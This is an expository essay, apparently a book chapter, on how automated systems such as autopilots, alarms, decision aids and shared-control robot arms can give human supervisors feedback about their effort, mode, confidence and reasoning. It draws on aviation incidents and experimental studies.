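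Norman's other example of an autopilot hiding a fault ended more safely. An airline captain described it in a report dated February 1987 to a voluntary NASA scheme for recording safety incidents. Soon after the aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer, who managed the fuel system, told the captain that he could not explain why the level in tank 3 was falling when all three engines were drawing fuel from tank 2.

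The captain sent the second officer to the cabin to look at the wing. While he was gone, the captain noticed that the control wheel had turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft immediately tended to roll. The second officer returned and reported that fuel was streaming from the wing. By then, one side of the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds heavier than the other.

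The autopilot had been turning the wheel to keep the aircraft level as the imbalance grew. None of the three crew members noticed the wheel until the second officer mentioned the gauge. This account is the captain's own, so it is weaker evidence than flight recorder data. But it shows the same pattern of silent compensation, in which a machine cancels the effects of a fault without reporting that its corrections are growing.

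### The autopilot and the first officer

Norman proposed two thought experiments to argue that feedback was the cause. In one, a captain hands control to the autopilot. In the other, the captain hands control to the first officer, who flies by hand. In both cases the captain is no longer flying, so from the captain's point of view the task has been automated.

Suppose that an engine then loses power or a tank leaks. The autopilot compensates, and the crew notices only by chance. If the first officer were flying instead, he or she would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for a reason. Norman concluded that the captain's loss of control over the details could not be the main problem, because it was the same in both cases, whereas only the first officer told the captain about the corrections.

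The comparison makes the thesis plausible but does not prove it, because Norman only imagined what the first officer would say. The two situations also differ in more than feedback. A first officer feels the forces on the wheel, understands that an aircraft in steady flight should not need more and more correction, and wants to survive the flight. An autopilot that reported its wheel position would still lack that understanding. To isolate the effect of feedback, an experimenter would have to compare two autopilots that fly identically, only one of which reports its corrections.

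One of Norman's own examples also casts doubt on the talkative first officer. In 1979, a commuter aircraft flew too low while approaching an airport on Cape Cod, Massachusetts. The first officer remarked on it, but the captain did not answer. This did not alarm the first officer, because the captain, who was also president of the airline and had just hired him, hardly ever answered. The captain was incapacitated and may already have died of a heart attack. The aircraft crashed, killing the captain and seriously injuring the first officer and six passengers.

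United Airlines had earlier studied this danger in a simulator by having captains pretend to become incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

Norman used the Cape Cod crash to show that people can lose touch with what is happening even without automation. That conclusion is fair, but it does not show that automation is harmless when it is involved. The crash also shows that people are not always good at giving feedback. On the China Airlines flight, the first officer did tell the captain that the speed was falling and, at about the time the captain disconnected the autopilot, that the aircraft was banking to the right, but the warning about the bank came too late.

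The thesis is most convincing as a claim about what designers can change. They can make an autopilot report that its correction is growing, even though they cannot keep every supervisor alert. But better feedback would not fix everything Bainbridge described, because an operator who knows exactly what the machine is doing may still have lost the skill to take over.

### Showing effort as well as results

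An invented example shows how much warning a report of this kind could give. Suppose a controller keeps an aircraft level and can correct up to 20 units of disturbance. A fault begins at minute 0, and the disturbance it causes grows from zero by 1 unit a minute.

For the first 20 minutes, the controller's correction is also *t* units, so it cancels the disturbance and the aircraft stays level. After minute 20, the correction stays at 20 units while the disturbance continues to grow. Only the uncorrected part, *t* − 20 units, affects the aircraft's attitude.

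A display of the aircraft's attitude shows nothing wrong until minute 20, when the controller cannot correct any further. A display of the controller's effort, meaning the size of its correction, shows a rise immediately. An alert set to sound at 5 units of effort would sound at minute 5, giving the crew 15 minutes' warning.

More generally, if *L* is the controller's limit, *a* is the level that triggers the alert and *g* is the growth of the disturbance per minute, the warning time is (*L* − *a*) / *g*. If the fault grows by 4 units a minute, the same alert gives 15 / 4 = 3.75 minutes, which is too short for a crew that needs four minutes to find the fault and respond. That crew would need the alert at 4 units, although 16 units would be early enough for the slower fault. A display should therefore show the current effort and either how fast it is growing or an estimate of the time left.

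The same reasoning applies to the China Airlines flight. The wheel passed 10 degrees between 10:12:40 and 10:13:10. An alert set at 10 degrees would have sounded at least 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit, and at least 1 minute 40 seconds before the captain disconnected it. The 10-degree threshold is hypothetical, and nobody can know whether the captain would have used the time well.

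Effort also matters to someone about to take over. In the invented example, a pilot who disconnects the controller at minute 19 sees a level aircraft but suddenly has to counter 19 units of disturbance. The crew with the fuel leak faced a mild version of this when their aircraft began to roll as soon as they disconnected the autopilot. A display of effort lets the pilot prepare for the force before taking the controls.

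Suppose a car's lane-keeping system steers slightly to the left to compensate for a tyre that is losing air. The car stays in the middle of its lane, so everything looks fine to the driver. If the system reaches its limit or switches off, the car pulls to the right. A display that shows only the car's position in the lane gives no warning of this, but one that also shows the steering correction does.

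An effort display cannot warn of every failure. If the disturbance jumps from 0 to 30 units, the controller reaches its limit at once, leaving no time for a warning. If the alert threshold is low, ordinary gusts may trigger false alarms.

### Losing track of the mode

A supervisor can know what a machine is doing now and still misjudge what it will do next. One reason is that many machines have modes, settings that change how the machine responds to the same input or situation. A mode error occurs when someone does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another.

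Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that the familiar idea of mode error no longer covered the problem. Early research dealt with devices such as word processors, which changed mode only in response to their users. An airliner's flight management system, a computer that can guide the aircraft along a programmed route, can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or to prevent an unsafe speed. A pilot who misses a change that requires a response can therefore make a mode error by doing nothing.

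The researchers asked pilots of Boeing 737-300s at one airline to describe occasions when the system had surprised them. They sent the survey to 887 pilots and received 135 replies, which included 28 reports of mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Most often, a pilot had told the aircraft to climb or descend at a certain rate, and the system had abandoned that mode because the speed was moving out of its permitted range. The rate of climb or descent could then change dramatically without any action by the crew. The survey shows what kinds of surprises these pilots had, but it drew too few replies to establish how common they were.

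An air traffic controller told one crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, but they did not change the planned altitude in the computer. When they reached the displayed point for starting the descent, the aircraft stayed level, even though all the relevant automatic systems were switched on. Its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why. When they did start the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to return it to the planned path. This triggered an alert at air traffic control, and the speed rose to the maximum permitted.

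Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in airline service, and six were finishing their training for it. Before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle moves the engines' throttles automatically. Below 64 knots, it pushes the throttles forward again if the pilot only pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it.

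Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. When the researchers asked about it directly, three realised their mistake, and two said they would hold the throttles back by hand in case they moved. Of the four who gave the right answer, one did not know the reason for it. The result shows that most of the pilots misunderstood which system would be controlling the engines. It does not show that 16 real take-offs would have gone wrong, because the pilots were only describing what they would do. Only five could name both main mode indications that should appear during the take-off run.

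#### The crash at Bangalore

Losing track of the mode can be fatal. In 1990, an Airbus A320 approaching Bangalore crashed short of the runway. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot had put the aircraft into open descent without realising it. In this mode, the engines run at idle, the aircraft keeps up its speed by pointing its nose down, and any altitude limits the crew has programmed have no effect.

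The pilot could enter open descent in several ways. The most obvious was to select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob. But if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, the system was already in its altitude acquisition phase, and selecting a lower altitude started an open descent without pulling the knob. This is what happened at Bangalore. The same action had a different effect because of a condition the pilot probably was not thinking about.

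The cockpit displays showed the active mode. Sarter and Woods think the pilot may not have watched them closely, because he did not expect his selection to change the mode. An aircraft approaching a runway is supposed to descend, so the descent may not have looked wrong at first. Meanwhile, the machine was holding the selected speed with almost no power, which required an excessive rate of descent. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. What the pilot knew is inferred from his actions, but the sequence shows how a correctly working machine can do something dangerous that its user never intended.

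#### The price of flexibility

Systems accumulate modes because each new one is useful for something. The flight management system in the 1993 research offered at least five ways to change altitude, and a pilot could choose the one that best suited the situation. Sarter and Woods point out in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that this flexibility requires the user to know more about the system and keep track of which mode it is in.

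The display can make it harder to tell which mode the machine is in. In one aircraft that Sarter and Woods discuss, pilots entered either a vertical speed or an angle of descent through the same display. A descent of 2,500 feet a minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost the same, so pilots had to check a separate mode indication to know which they had chosen.

The two pilots can also surprise each other. If one changes the mode without the other noticing, a button may not do what the other pilot expects, even though the machine is working as designed.

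### What feedback must carry

The cases point to five things that a supervisor needs to know, each of which bears on a decision about whether to step in:

- **What the machine is doing now.** This means the actions it is taking as well as their results. The captain whose aircraft was leaking fuel needed to know that the wheel was turning, because the aircraft's level flight was the result of that correction.
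- **How close its effort is to the limit.** A wheel position of 20 degrees means little unless the pilot knows that the autopilot's maximum is 22.9. The supervisor also needs to know how quickly the margin is shrinking.
- **Which mode it is in.** The display should show the current mode and its target, and should draw attention to any change that the user did not directly command.
- **What it will do next.** The crew waiting for their descent needed to know that the computer was not going to start it, and which entry was preventing it.
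- **Whether it has received a command and is acting on it.** A machine may receive an instruction, accept it and still not carry it out.

The simulated flight to San Francisco shows why a display should distinguish between receiving a command and acting on it. Seven of the 20 pilots at least once entered a new target, such as a different altitude, without activating a mode that would pursue it. Five of them were among the six pilots still finishing their training. They were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods contrast the computer with a human colleague, who would understand on hearing the new altitude that it was time to go there. The computer stored the number and needed a separate instruction to use it.

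When a system rejects a command, it should give an explanation that helps the user correct it. In the survey, 54 reports concerned entries that the computer refused. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for some entries. The computer displayed "Invalid Entry", so pilots knew that their command had failed but not how to fix it. Some missed a required altitude while they were trying to enter it.

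The user may need to know about limits that aren't physical. A lane-keeping system may be able to steer much more sharply but be about to stop detecting the lane markings. Endsley says that the interface should highlight the machine's state, modes and "boundary conditions", meaning the limits of the situations it can handle. Supervisors also need to know whether the machine is receiving good data, because its actions can look normal even when a sensor is faulty.

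For longer tasks, the user also needs to know when the machine will finish, so they can decide whether to wait beside it. A display that reads only "working" does not show whether the job will take two minutes or an hour. Bradshaw and colleagues use David Woods's term "strong silent automation" for machines that work capably but do not give people the signals they need to anticipate what comes next.

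These five items describe what the user should be able to find out, and need not all be on the screen at once.

### Why visible information goes unnoticed

The crews with a silent autopilot technically had the information. Both autopilots moved the same control wheel that the pilots used, so anyone who looked could have seen it turning. According to Norman, the central difficulty was that nothing drew the crews' attention to this information.

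While writing his paper, he took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a realistic Boeing 727 simulator, and the same thing happened again. The second officer missed the unusual wheel position even though he had read the original incident report. Normal cockpit work had drawn his attention elsewhere, and the group that analysed the replay concluded that the wheel was not a very noticeable cue anyway. One informal trial proves little about pilots in general, but it does show that telling people what to look for may not be enough.

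Users can be even less likely to notice when something disappears from a display. During the simulated approach to San Francisco, Sarter and Woods switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway at the correct angle. The signal's indicator and the bars that tell the pilot how to steer disappeared from the main attitude display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time the delays precisely, but their observation is a strong argument for indicating a failure by adding something to the display, because people easily overlook an absence.

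After noticing a cue, a pilot still has to work out what it means. One who sees the wheel turned to the right, for example, has to remember where it was earlier, decide whether the change is normal and think of a possible cause. Mode information takes similar effort when the current mode, the target and the planned route are on different displays. Sarter and Woods describe such indications as raw data that the pilot has to interpret. Interpreting them takes time and a correct understanding of how the system works.

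Poor feedback can weaken pilots' understanding of the system. If the machine does something unexpected and the display does not explain it, the pilot learns little. Pilots can also rely on a few familiar modes and avoid the parts of the system they do not understand, so gaps in their knowledge may stay hidden for years. After the simulated flight, some said they had never known about these gaps because they had never thought about the situations in the test.

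A designer can check whether information works as feedback by giving users their normal tasks in a simulator, introducing a slow fault without warning them, and recording when they notice. If most notice only after the controller has reached its limit, the display has failed, even if it showed the relevant number throughout.

### Why designers leave feedback out

Norman argues that machines give people poor feedback because the machines work without it. A thermostat needs to measure the temperature to control the heating, but it does not need to show anyone the result. Once an automatic device does what the customer asked for, the design task looks finished, and feedback seems secondary because it does not improve the device's performance under normal conditions.

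Tests can reinforce this mistake. If engineers measure only how accurately an autopilot holds its course, one that compensates for a fuel leak without alerting the crew scores well. The lack of feedback matters only when the leak exceeds what the autopilot can correct, which may never happen in testing. A company that employs a supervisor has already accepted that its machine may fail, so it should treat the information the supervisor needs as part of the equipment.

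Some feedback also disappears by accident. In older aircraft, moving throttles and changes in engine noise gave pilots clues about what the system was doing, though not necessarily by design. Sarter and Woods warn that new equipment may reduce or remove such clues. A quieter cockpit with fewer moving parts may be better in other respects, but the designer has to replace any information pilots got from the noise and movement.

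### Why constant commentary also fails

Norman warned that a machine that reports everything becomes a "back-seat driver" that second-guesses every action. People learn to ignore a voice that comments on each small steering correction, and may then miss an important comment. Alarms can have the same effect. Norman criticised cockpits in which each instrument had its own fixed threshold and buzzer, because the many unreliable warnings caused further difficulties.

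He preferred the ordinary conversation of an experienced crew, who mention things that seem odd, often before they know what is wrong. The second officer said that a gauge was falling when it should not have been, without diagnosing a fuel leak, and the captain began to investigate. A remark like this is useful because it covers only the odd reading, not every gauge.

A machine can do something similar for faults its designers have foreseen. It can calculate how much fuel each tank should have lost and compare this with the gauges. On the flight with the leak, the engines were drawing nothing from tank 3, so any steady fall in its level should have triggered a message. Norman thought a competent programmer could write such a check, or one that reports an unusual increase in steering correction. In 1989 nobody knew how to build a machine that would recognise the next, slightly different problem,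 so he called for more intelligent automation.

Even for foreseen faults, the form of the message matters. A small gauge can show effort continuously without interrupting the pilot, and an alert can draw attention to it when the margin is shrinking too fast. A brief visual signal may be enough for a routine mode change, but a change the pilot did not command may also need a sound. Without such distinctions, urgent messages are harder to notice among reports that everything is normal.

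Timing is harder to get right. An interface could hold back less important messages while the user is busy. But Sarter and Woods found that pilots change between levels of automation most often during climbs and descents, when they are already busiest, so a message about a mode change may be most disruptive when the pilot most needs it. Delaying the message for a minute could spare a pilot an interruption during a routine descent, but the crew at Bangalore had only 10 seconds left when they discovered which mode they were in.

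## Telling the user how sure the machine is, and why it chose as it did

A display of effort or mode shows a measurement or the machine's current setting. An alarm usually shows a conclusion, such as "fault", which may be wrong. Many alarm systems don't show how likely an error is, which depends on how rare faults are as well as how good the detector is.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. A detector catches 99 percent of faults and wrongly fires in 2 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong. A million checks would produce these results:

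| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| No fault | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,970 | 979,030 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 20,970 alarms are real, which is about 4.7 percent. This share is the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that there is a fault when the alarm sounds. If *p* is the share of checks with a fault, *h* the share of faults the detector catches and *f* the share of sound cases in which it fires, then:

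PPV = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.01998) ≈ 0.047

Catching every fault would raise the PPV only to 4.8 percent. The PPV is low mainly because sound cases far outnumber faults. If the detector wrongly fired in 0.2 percent of sound cases instead of 2 percent, the PPV would be about 33 percent, and two alarms in three would still be false.

The alarm raises the probability of a fault from 0.1 percent to 4.7 percent, and its silence lowers it to about 1 in 98,000. But a user who has dealt with 20 false alarms for each real one has good reason to expect the next to be false.

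Designers often accept many false alarms to miss as few faults as possible. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) summarises earlier research which found that when fewer than half of the alarms are real, people tend to respond more slowly or stop responding. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

Responding to every alarm is worthwhile if missing a fault is more than (1 − PPV) / PPV times as bad as responding needlessly. In the example, that ratio is about 20, so an operator should check every such alarm about a reactor's cooling but may sensibly ignore one about a printer's ink.

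### Alarms that show how likely a fault is

As a remedy, Sorkin and colleagues proposed in 1988 a likelihood alarm with several levels, each indicating a different probability that the fault is real. Suppose the detector in the example shows red for its strongest signals and amber for the rest. Red might cover 700 real faults and 300 false alarms, so 70 percent of red alarms would be real. Amber would cover the other 290 faults the detector catches and 19,680 false alarms, so only about 1.5 percent of amber alarms would be real.

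The user can now choose where to spend time, although the detector itself has not improved. Someone who responds only to red alerts deals with 700 faults in 1,000 responses, whereas dealing with all 990 faults would take 20,970 responses. The danger is that the user may start ignoring amber alerts, which include 290 real faults.

Wiczorek and colleagues tested such alarms on 44 master's students in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an automatic system checked containers of the finished product. After an alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no way to inspect it. The alarm systems were equally good at telling sound containers from faulty ones, and each gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. They differed in how many kinds of alert they used:

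| System | Alert | Share that were real | Average number the students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of alert | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two kinds | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three kinds | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made the most wrong decisions with one kind of alert and the fewest with three. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. Students did not differ significantly between the systems in how many faulty containers they failed to repair, although such misses are usually the more serious error when safety is at stake.

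The scoring may have contributed to this. Students lost two points for each miss and each needless repair, so a student with only red alerts would have lost fewer points on those alerts by ignoring all of them (about 29 misses) than by acting on all of them (about 39 needless repairs). A plant in which a miss could kill someone would need a different balance. Wiczorek and colleagues also point out that students ignored almost every yellow alert in the system with three kinds of alert. A simple alarm that stayed silent in those cases might have worked just as well.

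The students could not check an alert before acting, but many real operators can. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, gave some participants the option to look at the raw data. This improved their decisions about alerts with both simple and graded alarms, but checking harmed performance on their other task when the alarms were simple. The best results came from graded alarms combined with the option to check.

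### Trust that matches reliability

The cry-wolf effect is one way people's reliance on a machine can fail to match its performance. The opposite condition is calibrated trust, in which reliance rises and falls with how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) is the usual reference. Overreliance leads people to accept wrong output, and underuse leads them to reject correct output.

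Users can misjudge when to trust a system even if they know its average accuracy. Suppose a route planner is right 98 percent of the time in cities and 60 percent in the mountains. A driver who has heard that it is "90 percent reliable" and trusts it equally everywhere will check it too much in cities and too little in the mountains.

Trust also differs from reliance. An overworked operator may follow a system they distrust because they have no time to do anything else, while a skilled operator may do a job by hand despite trusting the machine. Researchers studying reliance therefore have to observe what people do when the machine's advice is right and when it is wrong.

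Overall accuracy can be misleading. If a machine's advice is right 75 percent of the time, a user who always agrees will be right 75 percent of the time without checking any of it. Two separate rates are more informative: the hit rate *H*, which is the share of right advice that the user accepts, and the correct rejection rate, which is the share of wrong advice that the user rejects. The false acceptance rate *F* is 1 minus the correct rejection rate.

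Let *H* be the proportion of right advice the user agrees with, and *F* the proportion of wrong advice the user agrees with. In signal detection theory, *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) measures how well the user tells right advice from wrong, where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Bias is measured by *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], and a more negative *c* means a stronger tendency to agree.

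Suppose a new display raises a user's hit rate from 80 to 90 percent, while the user still accepts half of the wrong advice. Then *d*′ rises from 0.84 to 1.28, and *c* moves from −0.42 to −0.64. The user discriminates better and is also more inclined to agree, but accepts just as much wrong advice, so the display doesn't help a designer who is worried about rare, dangerous errors.

### Liking, understanding and deciding

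Researchers often judge a display by how much users like it, how well they understand the machine, or how well they make decisions. A display can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) describes tests of an interface for managing unmanned vehicles. When the interface showed uncertainty, operators performed better, but usability appeared to fall. A company that relied on customer ratings might have removed the uncertainty information.

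Understanding a situation does not guarantee a good decision. A driver may know that the car is about to leave its lane and still steer too sharply. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance.

Liking, understanding and decision quality need separate tests. Questionnaires can measure liking. To measure understanding, a researcher can ask users what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Tests of decision quality must include cases in which the machine is wrong, because a user who always agrees with it does well whenever it is right. Trust ratings measure an attitude and are little evidence of decision quality. If the machine is less reliable than its users believe, a good display should lower their trust ratings.

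### Showing confidence in each recommendation

A machine can show how likely its advice is to be right, just as an alarm can show how likely a fault is. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested this with pilots who had to respond to ice forming on an aircraft. Some pilots saw a graph of the system's current confidence, while others knew only its overall reliability. The pilots with the graph were less likely to follow wrong advice, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

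*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a larger experiment with a less encouraging result. In each of 200 missions, 131 undergraduates chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. They had to weigh travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle, and allow for conditions such as rain. A program called the Recommender suggested a vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. The students had 25 seconds to accept the suggestion or choose the other vehicle, and then found out whether they and the Recommender had been right.

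Sixty-seven of the students saw a confidence label with each suggestion, and the other 64 saw no label. The students learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90 percent confident and "somewhat confident" meant 60 percent. The labels had no overall effect on decision accuracy, decision time, workload, trust or usability.

The students did use the confidence labels. When the label read "somewhat confident", they took longer and found the work harder. They also rejected more suggestions, both wrong and right, so they got no better at telling the two apart.

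The accuracy of low-confidence advice in each experiment can explain the different results. In the icing study, such advice was right only 25 percent of the time, so rejecting it all was a good rule. In the vehicle experiment it was right 60 percent of the time, so a student who could not check it should still have accepted it. When there are two options and the errors are equally bad, a confidence label changes the best choice only if advice with that label is right less than 50 percent of the time, and in that case the machine could recommend the other option.

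A label between 50 and 100 percent can still be useful because it shows the user where checking is most worthwhile. That matters most to people with other work to do. The students in the vehicle experiment had only one task, while participants in experiments where graded alarms helped had two. The researchers suggest that this may explain the difference in results, but the explanation needs a direct test.

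### Giving reasons

Confidence tells the user how much to doubt a recommendation but not where to look for the mistake. For that, the user needs to know something about the machine's reasons. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a model that many designers of such displays now use. Its three levels correspond to the parts of situation awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An autonomous ship that is turning to avoid a ferry might provide the following:

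| Level | What the machine reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it is doing and what it is trying to achieve | Turning right to pass behind the ferry |
| 2 | Why | The ferry is crossing from the right, so it has right of way |
| 3 | What it expects, and how uncertain it is | Will pass 900 metres behind the ferry, or between 700 and 1,100 if the ferry changes speed |

The levels are cumulative in most experiments, so a display at level 3 also includes levels 1 and 2. This makes it hard to say which piece of information caused an improvement.

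*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports a well-known test of the model. Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle, and a software agent offered a preferred plan and an alternative for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

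Performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not. Earlier experiments had found that transparency improved decisions but took more time and effort. The source of the errors may have helped users avoid that extra time and effort here, because when outside information makes a plan wrong, an explanation shows the user which assumption to compare with that information.

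The vehicle experiment with confidence labels also varied transparency. In half the missions, students saw how the Recommender ranked the criteria by importance. In the other half, bar graphs also showed which conditions the Recommender had considered, how much each had changed the score, and which vehicle it preferred on each criterion. With the fuller display, students decided faster, reported less workload, and told right suggestions from wrong ones more accurately.

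Almost all of this gain came from the students accepting right suggestions more often. They rejected wrong suggestions no more often than before. They became more inclined to agree, as measured by *c*, but this does not mean they accepted more wrong advice.

The layout of the graphs may partly explain why they did not help users catch more errors. When the Recommender overlooked rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. Users easily overlook something that is absent, as Sarter and Woods saw when pilots failed to notice that an indicator had disappeared. A display that listed every relevant condition and marked those the Recommender had left out might work better, but a machine often cannot identify the conditions it has missed.

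#### What reviews of the experiments found

The effect of an explanation depends on its design and on the task. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. In an experiment with 24 people using a decision aid, she also found no evidence that giving a reason for the output improved reliance or results. TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, summarised her in a talk announcement as concluding that there is little evidence that transparency works as a general principle, and that different ways of applying it in similar settings have produced contradictory results.

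Other reviews are more favourable. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites several that associate transparency with more accurate reliance and no increase in time or workload. Both positions can be right, because some displays help considerably while others do nothing or cause harm, and an average over ten such studies may be impossible to distinguish from zero. Because the evidence is mixed, designers have to test each explanation on the task it will be used for.

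An explanation may not need to appear on the display. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) used a simplified ship collision-avoidance task with an imperfect decision aid. Telling participants beforehand which features of the situation the aid considered led them to follow its advice more, and their performance improved. This takes up no screen space or time during the task. However, because it explains only how the aid generally works, it cannot alert users to an error in a particular case.

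### When explanations make wrong advice more acceptable

An explanation gives the user a chance to find an error, but it can also make the advice look well founded. The second effect is stronger when the explanation does not expose the error or the user does not examine the explanation closely. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an example from a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues. With more transparency, participants rejected wrong advice less often and became worse at telling it from right advice.

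A reliable machine gives users little reason to examine its explanations. In 2023, Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block of missions how reliable the automation would be. The fuller explanation helped people reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. The researchers concluded that participants who expected the machine to be right may not have looked closely enough at its explanations. This is a small example of the automation conundrum, in which users have the most trouble catching errors when errors are rare.

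*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) shows that explanations can also replace checking. With more transparency, participants verified the automation less and decided faster, but their decisions were no more accurate. The researchers count this as a benefit, which is reasonable if people reached equally good decisions with less work. But less checking would be a warning sign in a system whose explanations cannot reveal its errors. When the stakes were higher, participants checked more and rejected more wrong advice.

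A program that has no record of a bridge collapse could recommend the road that crosses the bridge, and truthfully explain that the road is the shortest, has little traffic and suits the vehicle. A driver who has not heard about the collapse may find this more convincing than a recommendation without reasons. Adding "assumes all bridges are open, last checked on Monday" would give the driver an assumption to question. These cases assume that the explanation accurately describes how the program reached its answer, which is less certain for systems that produce their reasons in ordinary language.

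The order in which information appears may matter too. *Deciphering automation transparency* notes that experiments usually combine extra information with a recommendation, which may encourage people to agree with the machine. An interface could instead show the calculated effects of rain and distance and leave the choice to the user. The user would then have no suggestion to accept, but would also lose the benefit of a recommendation that is usually right.

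*How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence* (2022), a review of research on human-AI teams, suggests that figures for confidence and past performance may be more useful than explanations and better at keeping people vigilant. However, in the vehicle experiment, explanations helped and confidence labels did not. The students in that experiment also learned after each mission whether the Recommender had been right, and Berger and colleagues expected explanations to help when people get such feedback.

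### Showing a robot's guess about its user's goal

Users can better judge a machine's uncertain conclusion when it concerns something they already know. In shared autonomy, a person and a robot control the same movement at the same time. For example, someone steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot predicts which object the person wants and helps move the arm towards it. Only the user knows for certain whether the prediction is right.

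Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested how a robot should communicate this guess. Their controller combined the user's movement *u*ₕ with the robot's own movement *u*ᵣ:

*u* = (1 − *α*)*u*ₕ + *αu*ᵣ

The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the robot's confidence in its guess. Suppose the user pushes right at speed 1, but the robot wrongly guesses that the user wants an object on the left and tries to move left at speed 1. The arm moves right at speed 0.4 if *α* is 0.3, and left at speed 0.4 if *α* is 0.7. Without feedback, the user sees the arm resist but does not know why.

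The experiment had 25 participants, whom the researchers recruited on a university campus. They used a game controller to steer the arm in two tasks. In the shelving task, they put bottles and condiments on the correct shelves. In the sorting task, they picked three specified items out of six in a cluttered space and put them in the right recycling bins. Each participant tried six arrangements in random order:

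- direct control with no help from the robot
- shared control with no feedback
- a box on a screen around the object the robot had guessed
- boxes around all the candidate objects, with names, colours and confidence scores
- a spoken name whenever the guess changed
- spoken confidence scores for each object above 40 percent.

All the shared-control arrangements used the same controller and the same method of guessing, so differences between them came from the feedback and how people responded to it. Many earlier studies could not isolate the effect of the feedback because they changed the controller and the display together.

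All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time the robot's guess matched the user's assigned goal and reduced the number of times the guess changed, which the researchers used as a measure of corrections. Users who could see or hear a wrong guess adjusted their steering, and the robot settled on the right object sooner. No kind of feedback was significantly better than another on either measure, so showing the robot's full range of guesses had no consistent advantage over showing only the leading one. But with 25 participants, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

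#### What the participants trusted and preferred

The effect on trust was weaker. In the sorting task, the single box raised average trust from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. No other feedback raised it significantly in that task, and no feedback did in the shelving task. After finishing both tasks, participants said that visual feedback helped them understand the robot's plan better than sound did, and made them trust the robot more.

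Their preferences depended on the task:

| Arrangement | Preferred for shelving | Preferred for sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 4% | 8% |
| Shared control, no feedback | 8% | 4% |
| One box | 24% | 48% |
| All boxes with scores | 52% | 16% |
| Spoken name | 12% | 16% |
| Spoken scores | 0% | 8% |

Half of the participants liked the detailed display in the simpler task, although it did not help them coordinate with the robot any better than a single box did. In the cluttered task, one participant did not look at the labels or numbers. Spoken scores were the least popular form of feedback, and one person found it impossible to concentrate while hearing them. Users can choose when to look at a screen, but speech comes while they are steering and may be out of date by the end of the sentence.

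Belsare and colleagues recommend making the robot's current guess obvious before adding details of its uncertainty. They also suggest using speech for brief announcements and matching the amount of detail to the task. Such choices can be difficult. The 40 percent threshold for spoken scores kept the messages short, but if the robot considered three objects equally likely, each would score about 33 percent and the user would hear nothing just when the robot was most uncertain.

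The results apply most directly to people who already know the right answer. A participant reaching for a bottle can see at once that a box around a cup is wrong. The students who chose between uninhabited vehicles had to work out whether the Recommender was wrong, so simply displaying its conclusion could not have helped them in the same way. Belsare and colleagues did not specifically recruit people with motor impairments, for whom many such robots are intended, and they call for tests with those users.

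### Ships supervised from shore

Operators of autonomous ships can rarely check the machine so easily. They may be in a control centre on land, with a narrow camera view, a delayed signal and none of the motion or sound that sailors use to sense what a ship is doing. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of how to keep these operators informed.

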